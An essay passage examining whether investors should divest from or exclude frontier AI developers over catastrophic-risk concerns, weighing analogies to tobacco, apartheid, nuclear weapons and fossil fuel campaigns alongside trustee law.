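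But imposing a risk isn't always wrong. A sober driver might kill a pedestrian, yet nobody thinks she wrongs everyone she passes. The danger is small, she takes precautions, and pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries and can vote on the speed limit. So whether an AI developer acts wrongly depends on how large the danger is, how carefully the company limits it, and what the people in danger get in return. The company is much more like the man with the revolver if Ruth's estimate is right, and more like the driver if Daniel's is.

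An investor can object to a safety lapse as wrong without having a view on superintelligence or whether it could cause extinction. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that for eleven months the company left them off in 133 million chats with contractors. If none of the contractors wanted a weapon, the lapse hurt nobody, but Anthropic still failed to take a precaution it considered necessary.

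The developers' own beliefs also matter. If the man fires a gun at someone, wrongly thinking it is loaded, he isn't innocent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a related argument when he asks only for adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say has a significant chance of causing extinction. A skeptic such as Daniel could think the danger is tiny and still object to people who carry on despite believing it is large.

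But Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is the chance that AI in general destroys humanity, and he believes that Anthropic makes this less likely. A doctor who operates on a patient with a 20% chance of dying isn't reckless if the patient would be in greater danger without the operation. The charge of recklessness is strong against a developer that believes it adds to the danger, but if the developer sincerely believes it reduces the danger, a critic has to show that this belief is unreasonable.

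If building frontier models is wrong, shareholders in the companies that build them can't easily avoid complicity. On Sandbu's account, owners authorize what managers do, and Anthropic states in its prospectus that its success depends on developing the best frontier models. Its shareholders are therefore in the same position as Philip Morris's. Shareholders in Microsoft or Amazon have a better excuse, because both companies have large businesses that don't depend on building frontier models.

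### Profit from a disaster that may never come

The benefit argument seems at first to fit AI poorly. Tobacco dividends come from what smokers paid for the product that harmed them. AI developers are paid by customers who want software or answers, and if AI caused human extinction, no investors would be alive to receive dividends.

Shareholders may still profit from the risk. Suppose a developer's models have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage but leaves most people alive. Insurance against it would cost at least $5 billion a year. If the company makes a profit of $20 billion a year without this insurance, a quarter of that profit exists only because other people bear the risk without payment. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders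 can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so the victims would bear the rest of the loss.

Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) complains that investors can buy a share of the gains but nobody can pay to avoid the potential harm. This version of the benefit argument works even if the disaster never comes, because the company saves the $5 billion every year. It also suggests that a shareholder could, instead of selling, give away the part of her gains that comes from the uninsured risk, perhaps to safety research. She would have to guess the amount, since nobody can quote a price for the insurance.

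### Who speaks for everyone

Campaigners against apartheid could cite a request from the people who stood to suffer. But the potential victims of an AI catastrophe include everyone alive, and no organization represents them.

The nearest thing to a call is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, launched in October 2025. Hardin (2026) gives its text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry.

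The people on the list have a stake in the matter, as everyone does, but nobody chose them to speak. COSATU's leaders answered to their members, whereas Hinton has no members who could vote him out if he turns out to be wrong. The list is more useful as a sign that people who agree about little else share the concern, so it is hard to dismiss as one political camp's obsession.

The statement also contains no request to investors. One signatory, the former American security official Jon Wolfsthal, wrote that developers "and their funders" should first know that the technology cannot escape human control. That comes close to a request, but he was commenting only for himself. Somebody who wants a ban could consistently keep her shares, because selling them would not bind every company as a law would.

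In a poll of Americans that the institute published alongside the statement, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarized this as 95% not wanting a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because people who oppose unregulated development may still want their country to build superintelligence first.

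The South African surveys suggest another reason for caution about the poll, since support for sanctions fell sharply once the question mentioned lost jobs. Support for waiting until scientists agree might similarly fall if the question mentioned that waiting could delay a cancer drug by ten years or let China develop the technology first. The poll also covers only Americans, who are about one in twenty-five of the people at risk.

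People not yet born can't answer a poll. Campaigners often speak for them, but developers can too, and may say that future children will want diseases cured. If humanity died out, most of those people would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether it is possible to wrong somebody who never exists. An investor doesn't need to settle that question, because the eight billion people now alive are enough to make the danger grave.

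The missing call matters less for this campaign than it would have for the campaign against apartheid, which put other people's jobs at risk. An investor who declines to buy shares in OpenAI imposes very little on anyone. The company exposes people to danger, so the company, rather than the investor, needs their consent. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, complained that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK".

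That complaint is right up to a point, but no power station or new drug could go ahead if everyone had to agree to it. A legislature's approval usually substitutes for unanimous consent, but it is a poor substitute here because a catastrophe would cross borders, and the US Congress cannot consent on behalf of Brazilians. The polls are therefore better evidence that AI companies lack permission than that the public wants investors to sell.

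### Forbidden products

Some investors already exclude makers of nuclear weapons because of harm that may never happen. Beatrice Fihn, who wants Norway's oil fund to keep excluding them, also signed the superintelligence statement.

The comparison fails in an important respect because we know what a warhead would do to a city, but not whether AI could cause the disaster at all. With a warhead, the only uncertainty is whether a government will fire it. Investors applying the Norwegian product test to AI would therefore have to estimate probabilities, which the test otherwise lets them avoid. A general-purpose model would pass the test anyway because its normal uses are mostly harmless.

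A fund could write a narrower rule against companies that try to build superintelligence, but it would be hard to decide which companies those are. Developers improve one general model after another, and no clear line separates a better assistant from the beginning of a superintelligence. A rule against models designed to help make biological weapons would be easy to apply, but it would exclude no frontier developer, because none sells such a model.

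The Norwegian fund's conduct test suits AI much better, because an unacceptable risk of a serious wrong is enough for a company to fail. The council could have examined whether a developer tests its models, isolates its agents and keeps its filters on. It might then have reached different conclusions about two developers that sell similar models. But people who disagree as widely as Ruth and Daniel would disagree about which risks are unacceptable.

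### Is there an AI equivalent of the carbon budget?

McKibben's argument against oil companies needed a measurable quantity, a limit that governments had accepted, and plans that would exceed it. Ben Caldecott, who earlier studied the stigma of fossil fuel divestment, is now helping to build a framework for AI that he calls Silicon Boundaries, a set of thresholds beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. By his draft reading, Anthropic directly touches on at least 20 of the 45 boundaries.

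An activity can touch on a boundary without crossing it, and society can move these boundaries, for example by training people or regulating the technology well. By contrast, a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount however well a country prepares. Caldecott and his colleagues also list fifteen questions on which reasonable investors may differ, such as whether to slow progress at the frontier, and leave investors to decide what they believe. Two possible answers to each question make 32,768 combinations. The framework is a sensible way to organize a trustees' meeting, but it can't show that a company's plans exceed what the world can bear.

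Developers' own safety thresholds look more promising, because they refer to particular dangers and outsiders can sometimes check them, as METR's finding about the early warning threshold shows. But the company sets these thresholds and can revise them, whereas ExxonMobil could not revise McKibben's limit. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

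The deeper difference is that an oil company planning to sell all its reserves does well only if the world misses its climate target, whereas an AI developer does well only if there is no catastrophe. The developer's shareholders are betting on safety, although it may be a bad bet.

Campaigners could make a closer analogy by comparing the schedule for building AI with the schedule for learning to control it. If a company's plan required it to build self-improving AI by 2028, and nobody could learn to control such a system before 2035, the plan could succeed only by luck. Mills reports that Anthropic concedes part of this in its prospectus, which warns that capabilities may advance faster than the company's ability to develop safety measures. But the argument lacks an estimate of how long the safety work will take, and until somebody can provide one, it will persuade only people who already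 think the companies are moving too fast.

### The case for financing careful developers

Some AI investors claim that financing a careful developer makes the world safer, whereas tobacco investors did not claim that buying Philip Morris shares would reduce smoking. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier shows what is possible and so raises the standard for its rivals.

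*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the evidence that Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin, gave each other. Amodei cites strong filters against biological weapons, support for SB 53, a delayed model and a damaging clash with the Pentagon. Calvin cites $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending to speed up AI research, abandoned commitments to pause, and a draft bill that would have overridden much of state law. Amodei admits some mistakes but stands by the overall record. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not good enough, which seems the fairest reading of both lists.

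The lists can't settle the main question, because it depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. The same filters and computing deals are compatible with the company lowering the chance of extinction or raising it. Suppose that chance would otherwise have been 10%. If rivals copy the company's precautions and the chance falls to 9%, its work saves 80 million lives on average. If they hurry to keep up with it and the chance rises to 11%, its work causes 80 million more deaths on average.

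In November the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement alleging that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Constantin reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. One was the economist Oliver Hart, who generally prefers that shareholders vote rather than sell their shares, but accepts that voting achieves little when a founder controls the votes.

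The case for financing careful developers resembles the case for staying in South Africa under the Sullivan Principles. In both, the argument is that an investor should tolerate a dangerous or unjust business because a good company can improve it from within. Sullivan made his case testable by giving the government two years to end apartheid. An investor who relies on the race to the top should also set a test by writing down what would make her sell, such as a developer releasing a model after outside evaluators had judged it too dangerous. Without such a condition, she could excuse anything the company did by saying that a rival would have done worse.

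The argument also applies mainly to new money, so someone who buys Anthropic's shares from another investor can't claim to be financing safety. It doesn't cover index funds either, because they buy shares in careless developers as well as careful ones.

### Whether the law would allow it

English charity law handles uncertain harm fairly well. Under the ruling in Butler-Sloss, trustees need only make a reasonable judgment, so experts don't have to agree. A charity that works to prevent global catastrophes could easily justify excluding frontier AI developers from its investments. A cancer charity would find it harder, because the same models might speed up its research.

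An English pension fund would need good reason to think its members shared the concern. A poll in which 64% want to delay superintelligence doesn't show this, since some of those respondents may want a law and still want the returns. The fund must also avoid a risk of significant financial detriment. Caldecott puts seven large companies tied to AI at about a fifth of the MSCI World, a widely used index of shares in developed countries. If they beat the rest of the index by 2.5 percentage points a year, excluding them would cost half a point a year, or $5 million on a $1 billion portfolio. A narrower exclusion would be much easier to defend.

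Trustees of American private pension plans may consider only what affects their members' benefits. They could point to the developers' uninsurable liabilities, which the companies themselves call a financial risk, but they would have to give the same weight to the chance of enormous profits. At most, these considerations would justify owning fewer of the shares while they were expensive.

The law is least helpful to an American university that wants to exclude AI developers from its investments. On Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's reading, the university would have to show that the exclusion served research and education, even though its own researchers probably use the developers' models every day. Their possible exception for abhorrent activities would not help, because no legislature has declared the building of frontier AI abhorrent. A ban on superintelligence would change that, but it would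 also leave little for investors to exclude.

### Which arguments carry over

| Argument | Does it carry over to frontier AI? | Why, or on what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Social injury, for harm already alleged | Carries over | Injured users and hacked organizations are ordinary victims, if the allegations are true |
| Social injury, for a future catastrophe | Carries over if | The developer breaks a safety rule, or the investor's standard counts a grave threat as an injury |
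| Kew Gardens principle | Carries over, as a duty to find out | Asking for evidence costs little; a duty to do more depends on the odds and on having some power |
| Taint | Carries over if | The developer exposes people to more danger than its precautions and benefits can justify |
| Benefit | Carries over if | Part of the profit comes from a risk that other people bear without payment |
| Victims' call | Does not, so far | The superintelligence statement asks governments for a ban and asks nothing of investors |
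| Exclusion by product | Does not | Normal uses are mostly harmless, and it is uncertain whether the product could cause the disaster |
| Exclusion by conduct | Carries over if | There is evidence that a particular developer takes unacceptable risks |
| Incompatible business plan | Does not, so far | Nobody has an agreed measure of the danger or a limit that developers cannot change |
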